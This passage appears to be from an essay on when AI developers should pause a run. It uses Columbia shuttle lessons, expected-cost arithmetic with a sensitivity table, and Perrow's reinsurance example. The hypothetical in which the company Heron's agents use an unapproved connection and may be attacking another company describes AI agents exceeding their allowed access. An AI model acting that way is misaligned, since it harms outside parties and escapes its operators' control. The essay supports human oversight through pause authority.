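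An AI developer can let anyone, including junior staff, pause a run, but allow only a named person who has heard from the other teams to restart it. This arrangement works only if pausing is itself safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable, just as a pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly toward another plane taking off. Engineers therefore have to design a safe stopping point in advance.

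The power to stop an operation also has to exist in practice. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this did not reflect reality. A year before the accident, an outside task force had proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed for a launch. The board thought the plan imperfect but agreed that such an office should be able to shut down launch preparations.

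The person with the power to pause also needs some idea of when to use it. Imagine that an alert shows Heron's agents using a connection that nobody approved. Stopping the work for two days would cost $200,000 in idle computers and staff time. If the agents are attacking another company, the harm will come to $50 million unless someone stops them now. Pausing is worthwhile when the expected harm is greater than the cost of the pause. If p is the probability of an attack, that means

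p × $50 million > $200,000, or p > 0.4%.

The company should therefore pause if there is more than one chance in 250 that the alert is serious. Most pauses at that threshold would be unnecessary, but the policy would still save money. Staff who pause for a false alarm have made the right decision and shouldn't have to apologize.

The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Pause above |
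|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.4% |
| The pause would prevent only half the harm | 0.8% |
| Customers lose another $100,000 while they wait | 0.6% |
| The harm would be $5 billion | 0.004% |
| The company counts only the $5 million it would pay itself | 4% |

In a real incident nobody knows the probability of harm. A clean record helps less than people expect, because it would take about 750 comparable alerts without harm to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 250, and no team will have that many for a new model. It may be easier to ask whether staff are confident that the risk is below one in 250 than to estimate it. If they have only just seen the alert, they probably can't be.

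People who are unsure often act on the explanation that seems most likely, which can be a mistake. Suppose the staff are 80% confident that the alert is nearly harmless, with a 0.1% chance of an attack, but think there is a 20% chance that something is badly wrong, in which case the chance of an attack is 3%. The overall chance of an attack is 0.68% (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 3%), so they should pause even though the most likely explanation favors continuing.

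A short pause to investigate may be better still. Suppose it costs $20,000 and reveals which explanation is right. Four times out of five, the staff will resume work, with a remaining expected harm of $50,000. Otherwise they will move to the full pause, which costs $200,000. The average cost is then $100,000, compared with $200,000 for going straight to the full pause and $340,000 for carrying on. The saving depends on the investigation being quick and reliable. If it takes two days or finds nothing definite, the company may as well have ordered the full pause.

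A company also can't escape the uncertainty by always assuming the worst, because a rule based only on imagined catastrophes would stop almost any experiment. Staff should be able to describe how the harm could happen, given what the model can actually do and access. They usually can't do this for a toy model on an isolated computer.

The last row of the table matters most when outsiders would bear the harm. If the company would pay only $5 million of the $50 million, in legal costs and lost business, it benefits financially from continuing until the chance of an attack reaches 4%. At a 1% chance, continuing costs the company an expected $50,000 and saves it the $200,000 cost of pausing. But continuing costs an expected $500,000 when everyone's losses are counted, so managers could calculate the company's interest correctly and still make the wrong decision for everyone else.

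Perrow calls this the "socialization of risk" and gives an example from insurance. A large reinsurer found that it made more money by trading the currencies in which customers paid their premiums than by choosing safe properties to insure. It hired more traders, cut its inspection staff, and insured riskier buildings to bring in more premiums. The trading profits more than covered the extra claims, while the public faced more fires and explosions.

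A pause also hurts outsiders, particularly those waiting for a tool that would help them, and the calculation should include that loss. But customers can usually tell a company how a delay hurts them, while the next company in Hugging Face's position won't know that the test is taking place and so can't ask anyone to stop. The person who decides on a pause should therefore count the full $50 million, and should not work for the manager whose budget pays the $200,000.
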